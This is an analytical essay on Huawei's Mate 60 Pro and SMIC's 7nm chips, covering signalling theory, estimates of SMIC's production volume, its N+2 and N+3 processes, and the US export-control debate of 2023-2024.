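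*Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) models a strong state that deliberately makes itself less effective to signal its strength, because it can fight better under a handicap than a weak one could. Huawei's phone was competitive despite a chip made on older machinery, which similarly suggests that its designers were skilled. But Washington had imposed that handicap, so Huawei was not showing confidence by accepting it.

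### When to reveal and when to conceal

Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that states sometimes have to demonstrate their military strength, because others find it hard to judge and may not be deterred by a capability they doubt. Much of the literature assumes instead that states hide their strength or show it off for prestige. Demonstrating a capability also lets a rival start working against it.

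*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) sets out when a state is likely to accept that risk. The decision depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same thing and how quickly the rival can fix the weakness that the capability exploits, as Long explained in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). A state can safely reveal one of several methods if the fix would take years, but it should hide its only method if the fix is easy. Cases where only one of the two conditions favors revealing are harder to judge.

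Green and Long's main example is the American ability to find Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s this ability gave the United States a unique warning of Soviet plans for war. American officials kept it secret because they thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines near home, where Soviet forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

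SMIC's only route to 7nm was a gap in the American rules, which still let Chinese factories buy foreign DUV tools, ostensibly for 28nm and older chips, and have foreign suppliers service them. Washington could respond faster than a navy can replace its submarines. It needed help from allies, but ChinaTalk judged that they had proved more willing than many expected. Nobody could take back machines already in China, though a ban on servicing would eventually stop many of them working. Green and Long's two conditions therefore imply that SMIC should have kept its 7nm capability secret.

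According to ChinaTalk, SMIC tried to keep its first 7nm chips quiet, but news of them in the summer of 2022 still helped push through that October's US export controls and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. This is the best available evidence that revealing a Chinese advance can backfire, although the controls also had other causes.

The 2022 reports also meant that revealing the phone a year later gave away less. In the early Cold War article *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, Brodie argued that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. Once a rival knows that, it gains little more without performance data or details of manufacture. A teardown shows the shape of the circuits but not SMIC's full manufacturing process. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) warn that disclosure can also spread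 the technology, but this hardly applies to a process that TSMC had already surpassed.

Huawei also had less choice than a navy does, because it could hide a new phone processor only by not selling the phone. It could still choose when to sell the phone and how much to say about it. Saying nothing would not have weakened the effect. Brodie notes that the first Soviet atomic test had just as much impact even though the American president, not the Soviet government, announced it. Huawei could likewise expect a foreign laboratory to identify its chip, and an American government was more likely to believe a laboratory than Huawei.

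### The sender's dilemma

Suppose Huawei or officials in Beijing did want to influence American policy. Proof that China had made a 7nm chip could persuade Washington that the controls were futile, or that they had a gap. Whether it is better to reveal the chip or hide it depends on whether Washington thinks tighter rules can still close that gap.

| | Washington thinks tighter rules can still close the gap | Washington thinks it is too late |
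|---|---|---|
| China reveals the chip | Washington tightens the controls, and China loses tools or servicing. Revealing hurts. | Washington has a reason to relax controls that cost American firms sales. Revealing pays. |
| China conceals the chip | The old rules stay, and factories keep buying tools. Concealing pays. | The old rules stay because Washington does not know they have failed. China misses a chance. |

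China cannot be sure whether Washington thinks tighter rules would work. Let *q* be the chance that it does, *L* what China would lose if Washington tightened the rules, and *G* what China would gain if Washington gave up, both compared with keeping quiet. Revealing a chip benefits China on average if (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *L*, which means that *q* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If tighter rules would hurt China three times as much as relief would help, *q* must be below 25%. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Washington does nothing.

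A single phone is badly suited to making Washington give up (the right-hand column), because it proves that SMIC can make an advanced chip but not how many it can make. Officials can still hope to stop SMIC from expanding. To convince Washington that it could not succeed, China would have needed to show production in volume. Brodie made the same point about weapons, which impress a rival more in substantial numbers than as prototypes. In August 2023 Huawei published nothing about SMIC's yield or monthly output, which would have been the most useful evidence if the purpose was to make Washington give up.

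Whether a Chinese producer gains by exaggerating or understating its progress depends on how Washington responds. A weak producer gains by exaggerating if Washington relaxes controls when Chinese chips look strong, while a strong producer gains by looking weak if Washington would tighten them. American officials therefore cannot simply discount every Chinese claim, because a company that fears new controls may be understating its output.

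In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes a more indirect aim of provoking a rival into spending money to counter a capability it only partly understands. Tighter chip controls do reduce American companies' sales, but they would also reduce Huawei's own supply of tools, so this aim seems an unlikely motive for releasing the phone.

Launching during Raimondo's visit would have sharpened the dilemma. Brodie thought that a disclosure has more effect in a tense period than in a calm one, and that displays of capability usually carry less political risk than displays of intent. A pointed date adds something like intent, and it draws more attention, including from members of Congress who want tighter rules, without improving the evidence that SMIC can produce in volume. ChinaTalk called the timing a "high-stakes move" by Huawei and the Communist Party and warned that it could prove "a cheap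 high not worth the crash", and Washington later added to its rules.

### The other people watching

Brodie observed that every military demonstration has an audience besides its target, and that its main use may be to reassure people at home. Huawei had several such audiences, and each gave it a reason to sell the phone other than changing American policy.

Chinese consumers are the most obvious audience. Huawei had lost customers to Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi after the United States put it on the Entity List, and a fast phone with a Chinese processor could win some of them back. This motive explains, without any theory of signalling, why Huawei would sell the phone as soon as it had enough stock, although it does not explain why the company said so little about the processor.

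Investors could also use the news. ChinaTalk credited the launch with lifting Chinese shares and national pride at a time of serious doubts about the economy. Huawei has no publicly traded shares, but SMIC, which made the phone's chip, does, and a successful phone is good publicity for it. But investors would have wanted evidence that production was profitable, and the phone provided no better evidence of that to them than to Washington.

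ChinaTalk suggested Beijing's funding bodies as the audience for the launch. They had the most money to offer, but officials deciding on a subsidy can ask to see the factory's yield figures in private, so they needed a public launch less than anyone else. The launch could still add public enthusiasm, which would make it awkward to refuse the subsidy. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in ChinaTalk, saw a risk that leaders pleased with a 7nm phone might neglect the slower work of building Chinese lithography machines, which could take 15 years, and so prolong China's dependence on foreign tools.

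### Is a product launch a signal at all?

On one view, Huawei released its phone as an ordinary commercial product, and foreign officials learned of SMIC's progress only because buyers could take the phone apart. Phone companies launch new models every year, and Washington does not treat a new Xiaomi phone as a message from the Chinese state.

Arms makers once disclosed far more than this for purely commercial reasons. In the 1870s the German manufacturer Krupp tested its new steel guns on a range lent by the German government and invited artillery experts from all the principal nations to watch, hoping to sell them guns. Brodie found that governments in this period seldom tried to keep new weapons secret, partly because private firms needed foreign customers. A foreign officer at the range could learn a great deal about German artillery even if no one in Berlin meant to warn him.

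Spence's model fits this case because his job applicants "need not think of [themselves] as signaling" when they pay for an education. They just want higher wages, and employers learn from what they do. Washington could learn from the Mate 60 Pro in the same way, whatever Huawei intended. In ordinary speech, though, a signal to Washington is meant for Washington. The objection is strong against calling the phone a signal in that sense, because the phone could be useful evidence even if no one sent it as a message.

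Huawei's closeness to the state weakens the objection only a little. E.J. Herold, who had worked on defence business at NATO and IBM, told International Security that companies want to sell but are careful not to harm the governments they depend on. He was talking about Western firms, but if the same holds for Huawei, that again suggests the state permitted the revelation rather than ordered it.

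Huawei's silence about the processor doesn't settle whether it was signalling, either. Brodie lists several ways to stage a disclosure, including leaks, apparent accidents and fanfare. If both fanfare and silence can count as signalling, neither is much use as a test for it. A better test is whether a company reveals something its customers have no use for. Phone buyers care about speed and price, but hardly any need to know how many wafers SMIC processes in a month or what share of the dies work.

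## Could SMIC make the chips in volume?

Three weeks after the phone went on sale, Gina Raimondo told the House science committee that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Chips on the Table*, 2024). She was testifying about semiconductor subsidies on 19 September 2023, and was responding to Representative Darrell Issa of California, who said that China had "bushwhacked" her with the launch and had proved it could reach 7nm. Raimondo admitted that she had been upset. She gave no figure for scale and did not explain what evidence her department had looked for.

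### What counts as scale?

Her other answers that morning suggest that she meant something large by "at scale". When Representative Rich McCormick asked what would happen if China seized Taiwan, she said that the United States had to make AI chips at home and at scale, because AI needs them in massive numbers. She hoped that new "at-scale fabs", or chip factories, would be running in America within five years, and said that such a factory would employ 5,000 people. A production line that keeps one expensive phone in stock would not meet that standard, though it would meet a phone maker's. A factory manager might take "at scale" to mean a yield high enough to make the chips profitable. SMIC could fall short of that and still produce millions of dies at a loss.

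Raimondo was also describing the evidence as of September 2023. Her statement would still have been accurate when she made it even if SMIC had gone on to sell 7nm chips in volume in China the following spring. But she offered it as good news, which it was only if the lack of evidence meant that SMIC probably couldn't make the chips in volume. That stronger claim can be checked against later sales.

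Some outsiders had already concluded the opposite. In early September, as its engineers began examining the phone, TechInsights wrote that N+2 allowed SMIC to manufacture at scale after earlier yield problems. It published this before its laboratory had confirmed the process, so it was probably reasoning from the kind of product Huawei had launched.

A week before the hearing, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the export controls were failing. They compared a small processor core found in both Huawei's chip and a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a newer process. The core's speed and power use were about the same in both chips, which they attributed partly to SMIC's good yield and Samsung's poor one. This evidence about yield is indirect, because outside testers never see the faulty chips.

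### Counting the phones

Each Mate 60 needs one processor, so the number of phones sold gives a minimum for the number of working chips SMIC had made. Sales forecasts at launch varied widely. TechInsights expected Huawei to ship 5 to 6 million Mate 60-family phones over about two years, though it made this forecast before confirming that the phone had 5G. TechNode's *Huawei Mate 60 series may achieve sales of 20 million units* (2023) reported a prediction by the Chinese site Icsmart that sales would exceed 20 million if Huawei could maintain its supply chain.

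Counterpoint Research counted a modest 1.6 million Mate 60 sales in the first six weeks, which ended about three weeks after Raimondo testified. A 300mm wafer has room for roughly 600 dies the size of the phone's processor, which is 107 square millimetres. If half of them worked, 1.6 million phones would have needed about 5,300 wafers. A factory that stockpiled dies for six months could have supplied them by making about 900 wafers a month, which is very little for a commercial chip factory, so Raimondo's statement was fair when she made it.

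Her reassurance did not last the year. The research firm Canalys counted 7 million phones with HiSilicon processors in the last three months of 2023, according to Evertiq's *Mediatek leads the smartphone chipset market*. PhoneArena's *Value of phones shipped with Huawei's Kirin chips soared almost 25,000%* puts the increase in the number of phones over a year earlier at 5,121%, so Huawei had shipped only about 134,000 of them in the last quarter of 2022. By then it had almost stopped selling phones with its old TSMC-made processors. PhoneArena attributes the jump to the Mate 60 series and SMIC.

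Evertiq also reports that HiSilicon earned $7 billion from those 7 million units. That is $1,000 per unit, which is what a flagship phone costs and far too much for a processor, so the figure is almost certainly the value of the phones, as in PhoneArena's headline. The price supports the view that most of the phones were Mate 60s. If so, Huawei shipped more Mate 60s in one quarter than TechInsights had expected in two years.

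Huawei's total sales were larger. IDC's *Apple Captures the Top Spot in the China Smartphone Market in 2023* (2024) gives the company 13.9% of the 73.6 million phones shipped in China that quarter, or about 10.2 million. If both firms counted correctly, at least 3 million of those phones used other companies' chips. The IDC figure also contradicts a Weibo rumour, repeated in Wccftech's *Huawei Reached New Milestone With Its Mate 60 Series Launch*, that Huawei had shipped 30 million Mate 60s in four months. That would be almost three times IDC's count for all Huawei phones in China during the busiest three of those months.

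In 2025 Huawei led the Chinese phone market for the first time in five years, shipping 46.7 million phones for a 16.4% share, according to IDC figures reported by Peng in *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*. IDC counts phones by brand rather than by processor, and some Huawei models don't use advanced chips, so 46.7 million is an upper limit on how many phones sold in China that year could have contained SMIC's best processors.

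### From phones to wafers

A factory can make up for a low yield by processing more wafers, so sales show only which combinations of yield and capacity are possible. The table below gives the number of wafers SMIC would have needed each month at three assumed yields. The 2023 figures use the 600 dies per wafer calculated above. The 2025 figures use about 460, because the Kirin 9020 in Huawei's Mate 70 Pro has a larger die of 136.6 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*.

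| Assumed yield | Wafers a month for 7 million phones in late 2023 | Wafers a month for 46.7 million phones in 2025 (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13,000 | 28,000 |
| 50% | 7,800 | 17,000 |
| 70% | 5,600 | 12,000 |

The 2023 column assumes that SMIC made all the dies in the quarter when Huawei shipped the phones. If SMIC had spread production over six months, the monthly figures would be half as large.

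Published estimates of SMIC's capacity are imprecise. In *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the bank UBS that all Chinese production at 28nm and below would be 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and infers that SMIC's 7nm lines produce considerably fewer. UBS wrote of "combined capacity expansion", so its figure could cover only the lines China was adding, not the total. The same article describes a Chinese plan to raise 7nm and 5nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

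With 20,000 wafers a month and a 50% yield, SMIC could have supplied every phone Huawei sold in China in 2025 and had about 3,000 wafers a month left over, but at a 30% yield it could not have supplied them all. SMIC also needed those wafers for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, which it makes at 7nm and which have much larger dies, so each wafer used for phone chips left one fewer for AI chips.

TrendForce (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that SMIC would double its 7nm capacity in 2026. This does not show that the yield was good, since a factory with a poor yield needs more wafers to make the same number of chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, because the government ordered it to. If Hua Hong can make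 the processes work, estimates based on SMIC's factories alone will understate what China can produce.

American officials later claimed that SMIC could not make as many 7nm chips as Huawei wanted, according to Sohail's *SMIC May Not Have Sufficient Capacity To Fulfill Huawei's 7nm chip Demand*. This is much easier to defend than the claim that SMIC could not mass-produce them, and it is compatible with sales of millions of phones. Those sales indicate that SMIC was manufacturing 7nm chips in volume by the end of 2023, but they don't show whether it reached the scale Raimondo had in mind for AI.

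### What specialists already knew

TechInsights had found a 7nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so Issa was wrong to treat the phone as the first proof that China had reached 7nm. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* called the chip the most advanced SMIC product the firm had seen. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, the chips had been shipping since July 2021, two years before Raimondo landed in Beijing.

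Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected the 2022 discovery, because they had long known of tape-outs on the process. A tape-out is when a designer sends a finished chip design to the factory.

Specialists disagreed over whether the chip deserved the 7nm label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared three of its basic dimensions with those of TSMC's 10nm process. The spacing of the transistor gates and of one important wiring layer matched, but SMIC's fins were further apart. TechInsights stood by the label after a closer comparison with TSMC's 7nm process, and its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reports many similarities between the two. Initial images had suggested a close copy, and TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its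 technology. Jones's and TechInsights' findings can both be right, because node names are only loosely defined.

A mining chip is an easy product for an immature process. It repeats one simple calculation across many identical blocks, and this one did not contain the dense memory cells that a phone processor needs. SMIC also made it in small quantities, which according to TechInsights, the leading teardown firm, left it less exposed to variations in production. When asked in 2022 why SMIC wasn't advertising the process, TechInsights said it had no way of knowing but expected production capability to be "very limited". Raimondo's position in September 2023 was close to TechInsights' view a year earlier.

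The phone showed specialists who had followed the mining chip that SMIC's 7nm process had become dependable enough for a mass-market product. Huawei had committed its most important phone to the process. TechInsights described this process, N+2, as the first advanced Chinese process in commercial use with embedded memory cells, which made it possible to design and manufacture a complete phone processor in China. Patel and his co-authors were more struck by the chips that connect the phone's radio to its antenna, because many people had thought China could not make them.

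### From N+2 to N+3

SMIC then stayed on N+2 for more than two years, using it for the Kirin 9000S in 2023 and for its successors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. Because SMIC had no denser process, Huawei enlarged the die to improve performance. The 9020's die was more than a quarter larger than the 9000S's, which gave designers more room for circuits but cut the number of dies on each wafer from about 600 to about 460.

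SMIC's next process, N+3, arrived in late 2025. Observers had guessed that Huawei's new Kirin 9030 used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap showing which was right, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that a Kirin 9030 from a Mate 80 Pro Max was made with N+3. TechInsights called N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and found it significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

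SemiAnalysis, which had built a laboratory to compete with TechInsights, published its own teardown in June 2026. To compare processes fairly, it calculated transistor density from the sizes of two standard circuit blocks, weighted 60% and 40%. By this measure, SMIC's N+3 process had 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that improved on TSMC's 7nm. SMIC reached this density without the EUV machines that TSMC used for N6.

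N+3 is denser than N+2 but harder to produce. Its finest wires repeat every 32.5nm, 19% closer together than on N+2. SMIC can't make wires that close by doubling each printed line, as TSMC can for N6, whose wires are about 40nm apart, so it has to turn each line into four. The 9030's die is also about as large as the 9020's, because Huawei used the extra density for more processor cores and larger caches. N+3 therefore gave Huawei a better chip but no more chips per wafer, and the extra steps probably lowered the yield, at least at first.

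The finished chip performed like those in leading Android phones from three years earlier, but it was further behind on power efficiency. On one standard test, Apple's low-power core did 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Huawei's designs and SMIC's process both contribute to that difference.

STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC could follow N+3 with N+4, a process about as dense as TSMC's 5nm, but they expect that step to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the move to N+3. Huawei still had to make its best phone processor on a less dense process five years after losing access to TSMC's 5nm.

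### Chips mistaken for 5nm

Observers twice wrongly thought that SMIC had reached 5nm between the launches of Huawei's Mate 60 and Mate 80 phones. The first time was in late 2023, when Huawei launched the Qingyun L540, a laptop with a 5nm Kirin 9006C processor. After the surprise of the Mate 60, many people suspected another Chinese advance. TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and found that TSMC had made the chip, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei teardown shows 5-nm laptop chip made in Taiwan, not China*.

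There was strong evidence that TSMC had made the laptop's processor. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the die had the same process and wiring layers as the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made. The package dated from the last week of August 2020, about two weeks before TSMC's final deadline for shipping to Huawei, so the processor had been in storage for more than three years. China Daily had repeated a guess that the Mate 60 Pro used stored TSMC chips, which was wrong about that phone but would have been right about the laptop.

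The second false alarm was about the Kirin X90, the processor in Huawei's MateBook Fold laptop, which launched in May 2025. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* presented it as a possible 5nm chip that might worry American lawmakers, and The Standard's *Huawei's new laptop uses older China-made chip, US curbs stall SMIC* describes widespread industry speculation that it was made on N+3. On 23 June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that SMIC had made it on N+2, the process used for the 2023 phone. The exaggeration came from other people. Huawei had not explicitly claimed that the laptop contained a more advanced chip, though its silence left room for the rumour.

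TechInsights also concluded from the X90 that SMIC had probably not yet achieved a 5nm-equivalent process it could run at scale. It was then using "5nm" as another name for N+3, which it called "elusive". Less than six months later, it was examining a phone with an N+3 chip, the Kirin 9030. Since a chip can take more than three months to make, SMIC had probably started producing the Kirin 9030 by early September, within about ten weeks of the June report. TechInsights was closer to right that SMIC lacked a 5nm equivalent, because its later measurements showed that N+3 was well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm.

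## How was the phone read, and did it change US controls in 2023 and 2024?

On 5 September 2023, a week after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would not assess its processor, telling reporters that the government needed "more information about precisely its character and composition", according to CNN (2023). TechInsights had already identified the chip. Bloomberg's *US Seeks Details on Made-in-China Huawei Chip as Debate Grows* (2023) notes that the firm did its teardown for Bloomberg News, which further weakens the claim that Huawei arranged the teardown.

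That month, *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, surveyed the reactions. It found that hawks who wanted much tighter controls and supporters of engagement who thought controls futile both called the chip a heavy blow to President Biden's policy. The administration later argued that the chip showed the policy was working, while many chip engineers thought it showed little they didn't already know.

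### The administration's first response

BIS was slow to accept the teardown. On 15 September its spokesperson still referred to a "purported 7nm chip", and told Radio Free Asia (2023) that the restrictions since 2019 had "knocked Huawei down and forced it to reinvent itself" at substantial cost. By then the Commerce Department had begun investigating whether anyone had broken US export rules in making or acquiring the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Probing Huawei's New Smartphone for Potential Export Violations, Official Says* (2023). Data Center Dynamics reported that in March 2024 Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told Congress the inquiry was still open, though his department believed SMIC had "potentially" broken the rules.

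Raimondo's tone had changed by 4 October 2023, two weeks after she told the House that she had no evidence of 7nm production at scale. At a Senate hearing that day, she called the reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" and said "we need different tools". The Standard reports that she asked for more resources for enforcement and pointed to a stalled bill that would widen her department's authority over risky technology transactions, and to an alternative from Senator Maria Cantwell. She would not discuss the Huawei inquiry but, according to Lim, mentioned a $300 million fine on the disk-drive maker Seagate for illegal sales to Huawei. BIS could lower the technical limits on chips and machines without Congress.

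### The case that the controls were too loose

Ten House Republicans, including the chairs of the Foreign Affairs, Energy and Commerce, and Armed Services committees and the select committee on China, wrote to Estevez on 14 September. They argued that American technology is so common in the chip supply chain that a Chinese 7nm chip for Huawei suggested a violation, and accused BIS of failing to write or enforce effective rules (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). Their seven demands included full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC (which would freeze their American assets and stop Americans dealing with them), the end of every existing licence, and criminal charges against executives. Rubio (2023), then a Republican senator, wrote to Raimondo the same day that the phone showed the "woeful inadequacy" of the administration's "small yard, high fence" approach, meaning strict controls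 on a narrow range of technology.

The chairs were right about the American technology. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says that no 7nm factory anywhere runs without controlled US technology, and cites industry experts who thought China's toolmakers combined could not supply even 10% of the kinds of advanced equipment such a factory needs. But SMIC could have bought every machine legally. The legal case against SMIC is stronger on how it used the machines, because the 2020 rules require a factory to have a licence to make chips for Huawei with US equipment, no matter when it bought the equipment. CSIS thought SMIC seemed to have broken this rule.

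The chairs also complained that BIS had approved licences worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" for companies such as SMIC. The documented total is smaller, at just over $100 billion between November 2020 and April 2021. Nearly $42 billion of that was for SMIC's suppliers, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 BIS refused nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced factories. The complaint therefore fits the period when SMIC was equipping its 7nm line better than it fits 2023.

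SemiAnalysis supplied the technical argument. Most of the machines in a 28nm factory also work at 7nm, and SemiAnalysis claimed that SMIC was lying when it said it was buying them for the older process. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Zhang and Schneider (2023), in *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, that the Entity List did little because SMIC could buy through shell companies and BIS handed out licences "like candy". He thought that foreign suppliers should be able to tell how their machines were being used, though he allowed that some might simply not know. He gave the example of a service engineer asked to help with a copper line at 36nm, who should know that no 14nm process uses one.

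CSIS asked its industry sources about the smuggling claims and got conflicting answers, none of them backed by proof. One source called illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant". Others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false, and that third parties, not American firms, were diverting the parts.

The controls were loose even apart from smuggling. CSIS's sources said that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move from 14nm to 10nm and below, so the 2020 rule against items "uniquely required" for advanced chips covered very little. China's imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Japan's controls took effect only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and Dutch firms could deliver machines under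 earlier licences until the end of the year.

Enforcement problems also continued. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments of about $72 million worth of sensors to Huawei or its affiliates between September 2020 and September 2024. The shipments continued for a year after the Mate 60 Pro appeared, but the case doesn't show how SMIC got its machines.

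SemiAnalysis also expected Huawei and SMIC to have a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions did not change, and thought a process with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre was possible without EUV. SMIC's N+3 arrived in late 2025 with 113.4 million, by SemiAnalysis's later measurement. The forecast was roughly right about the date and too high on density, but the restrictions did change, which may explain some of the shortfall.

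### The case that controls made China more self-reliant

China's foreign ministry and the chairs drew opposite lessons from the phone. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, said American curbs would "only strengthen China's resolve and capability to seek self-reliance", according to International Business Times' *A Huawei Smartphone With A 7nm Chip* (2023). Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, made a similar argument after the launch. Noahpinion suspected that he simply wanted to sell more machines to China.

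The phone is weak evidence for this view. SMIC made the chip on imported machines, and CSIS reports that SMIC had been working on its N+2 process since at least early 2020, more than two years before the October 2022 controls. The earlier rules against Huawei probably helped SMIC in one respect, by sending it a demanding customer that had previously ordered its advanced chips from TSMC.

Chipmaking machines are a better case. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that Chinese chipmakers had to compete with the best foreign factories, so given a free choice they would have avoided inferior Chinese tools. The October 2022 controls took away much of that choice and gave Chinese toolmakers a way into leading factories, where they could improve their products. The article predicts that by 2028 every new chip factory in China will be able to run with half its tools made domestically,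 which it says would have been inconceivable in 2022.

The mechanism is plausible, but the shift began before the October 2022 rules. CSIS cites an estimate that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, though the tools sold were overwhelmingly for making older generations of chips. By May 2021, more than 800 people at the memory maker YMTC had spent two years working on removing American suppliers. The US blacklisting of Huawei and other Chinese companies, which began in 2018, could explain the shift better than the later rules.

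Noahpinion objected that if the controls helped Chinese technology, Beijing would not keep trying to get rid of them. Shortly before a G-20 summit, China had suggested trading action on climate change for an end to the controls. The objection works well against the view that China gained overall, but less well against American Affairs' claim, because a government can object to controls that hurt it now even if they leave it with a stronger industry later.

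It also does not follow that Washington should have relaxed the controls. An Australian commentary, The Strategist's *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* (2023), accepted that sanctions had "fuelled innovation" in China but called for tighter ones. It argued that Chinese companies would not go back to American suppliers, so relaxing the rules would only help them advance faster. CSIS similarly distinguished controls that fall short of some of their aims from controls that are strategically useless.

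### The case that the controls were working

In April 2024, nearly eight months after her trip, Raimondo told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the phone showed "the export controls are working" because its chip was "years behind" American ones, according to Quartz. That August, unnamed US officials travelling with Sullivan called the phone technically mediocre and mainly a propaganda tool, according to Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024).

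Huawei's sales support Raimondo's position better than the chip does. According to CSIS, the company sold 240 million phones in 2019 and in early 2023 hoped to sell 30 million that year. Part of the drop came from selling its budget brand, Honor, but Huawei sold Honor because of the controls.

The chip was probably expensive to make, too. Kirk Yang, an investor and former technology analyst quoted by Lim, thought Huawei and its partners were "probably losing money on every chip". Wennink, by then retired from ASML, told Bloomberg that for anyone without EUV machines "the yield is going to kill you". Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield was roughly 50%, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7nm production in 2017.

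SemiAnalysis had heard a more favourable figure from its sources in China, about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is *e* to the power −*AD*, where *A* is the die's area and *D* the density of defects. For the phone's 1.07 square centimetre die, this gives about 86%. The formula does not account for dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power, and Patel said that these usually make up most of the loss. Both figures could therefore be right, though both come from unnamed sources.

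The Chinese state could have afforded production even at the lower yield. CSIS assumed a price of $10,000 a wafer and output of 35,000 wafers a month, SMIC's reported target for 7nm. The entire output would then cost $4.2 billion a year, and China was setting up a $40 billion chip fund.

Raimondo's argument is incomplete because SMIC was already well behind TSMC when the controls began, so its lag in 2023 doesn't show that the controls made a difference. The best evidence that they did comes from industry sources, who told CSIS that ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China when the Dutch government stepped in, and that SMIC was planning to develop a process for them with European laboratories such as imec. With those machines, SMIC would probably have got further by 2023.

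But that ban dates from the Trump administration. According to CSIS, Biden's October 2022 rules aimed to push Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice. SMIC advanced instead. The controls as a whole may well have held China back, as Raimondo said, but the phone is evidence that the rules her own department added in 2022 were not effective.

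### The case that the chip changed little

Chip engineers had less reason to be surprised. James, the TechInsights engineer, blamed the media and politicians for the belief that nobody could make 7nm chips without EUV. The Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan, quoted by Noahpinion, compared the policy to banning a fast jet engine and forgetting that an aircraft can carry four slower ones. According to CSIS, SMIC already had the equipment to make a phone chip in 2021 and mainly lacked practice.

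The news had also leaked by July 2023, when research firms told Reuters that they expected Huawei to return to 5G phones by the end of the year with chips from SMIC (Tanna and Cherney, *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough*). CSIS was surprised that so many American leaders had not seen the chip coming, and hoped that the information had merely failed to reach them.

This is the best explanation of how the phone came about. But if engineers could predict the chip from the machines China was allowed to buy, the officials who wrote the rules could have too. Doug O'Laughlin told Zhang and Schneider that the rules had loopholes "you could drive a bus through". ChinaTalk suggests that the administration had accepted some of this risk. It set its limit at 14nm partly because it feared that the Dutch, Germans and Japanese would not support anything stricter, and it probably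 assumed that DUV machines could not make AI chips competitively at scale.

The phone could also have made allies less willing to help. Companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea already worried about losing Chinese sales, and The Edge Singapore warned that signs that American equipment was still reaching China would reduce their governments' interest in joint controls. But a year later, the Dutch and Japanese governments were negotiating further limits with Washington.

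### The October 2023 rules

On 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone went on sale, BIS tightened its controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Some experts had predicted such a response. Matthew Bey, an analyst quoted by The Japan Times (2023), said the phone would "necessitate tactical changes" in the controls. McCaul and Gallagher, the chairs of the Foreign Affairs and China committees, wrote to Sullivan on 6 October that SMIC's advances showed the rules needed updating, according to *Lawmakers Press White House for Tougher Enforcement of China Chip Rules* (2023).

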